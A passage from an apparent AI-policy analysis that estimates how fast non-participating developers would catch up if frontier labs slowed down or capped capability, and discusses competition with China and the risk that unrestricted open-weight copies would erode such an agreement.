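How long such an agreement could last depends on who stays outside it. Suppose only OpenAI and Anthropic join, and each outsider starts as far behind as its September score on the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests. Suppose too that the outsiders' research speeds still match the chips they had at the end of 2025. Google would catch up with OpenAI, slowed to 58%, after about a year. Meta would take just under three years, and xAI about eight, because it would be only slightly faster than the slowed OpenAI.

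A Chinese developer whose own research moves at a quarter of OpenAI's normal speed would not catch up at all. These rough figures suggest that Google's participation would matter more than that of all open-weight developers combined.

A fixed cap on capability would last much less time than a slowdown. If the leaders stopped at the level of Anthropic's best internal model, open-weight developers could reach it in about five to eight months, provided they could still learn from the leaders' models or make up the difference themselves. After that, a developer working at a quarter of the leaders' usual speed would make three months' worth of the leaders' usual progress in a year. The leaders would probably resume before that year ended. The cap would give safety researchers perhaps half a year, which is useful only if they can reach the next milestone in that time.

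Anthropic promises in its policy to delay for a limited period, only while it has a significant lead. Amodei's call to pace the frontier and the 2023 proposal by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever focus on the most advanced systems. Dean and Larsen include an appendix on how an agreement could cover frontier companies alone. All of these approaches only need the frontier companies to use the time well before others catch up.

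Anthropic's policy also contains the main argument on the other side, that developers with weak protections would set the pace if careful ones stopped. Altman raised a national version of this concern in July 2024, when he described a choice between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI" and set out how the first could prevail, according to *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024). On that view, who takes over the lead matters as much as the time gained. But the risk of losing the lead to China is small if Treasury Secretary Bessent is right that Chinese developers "can never get ahead" by distilling American models. People who fear losing it must think he is wrong, or expect Chinese developers to do much more research of their own.

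Chinese developers could join, but suspicion of American motives is an obstacle. *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, accuses Anthropic of using AI safety to capture regulators and says that nearly everything Amodei does raises barriers for Chinese companies. Its writer, a commentator who is neither a developer nor an official, also criticises Chinese developers for neglecting safety research and warns that this could keep their models out of banks, hospitals and foreign markets. That risk gives them a commercial reason to adopt some safeguards even without an agreement, though not necessarily to slow down.

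Followers could also undo an agreement without overtaking anyone. If the leaders slowed to 58% of their normal speed, a copier that stayed four months behind would trail them by only 2.3 months of progress at the normal speed. More customers would settle for the cheaper copy, and each leader would have more reason to leave the agreement. An open-weight model with High capability and no safeguards could also meet the condition under which OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards, even while the agreement on capability was still in force. An agreement among three to five companies would therefore have to cover safeguards as well as speed, and its members would have to decide in advance what to do when an unrestricted copy appears.
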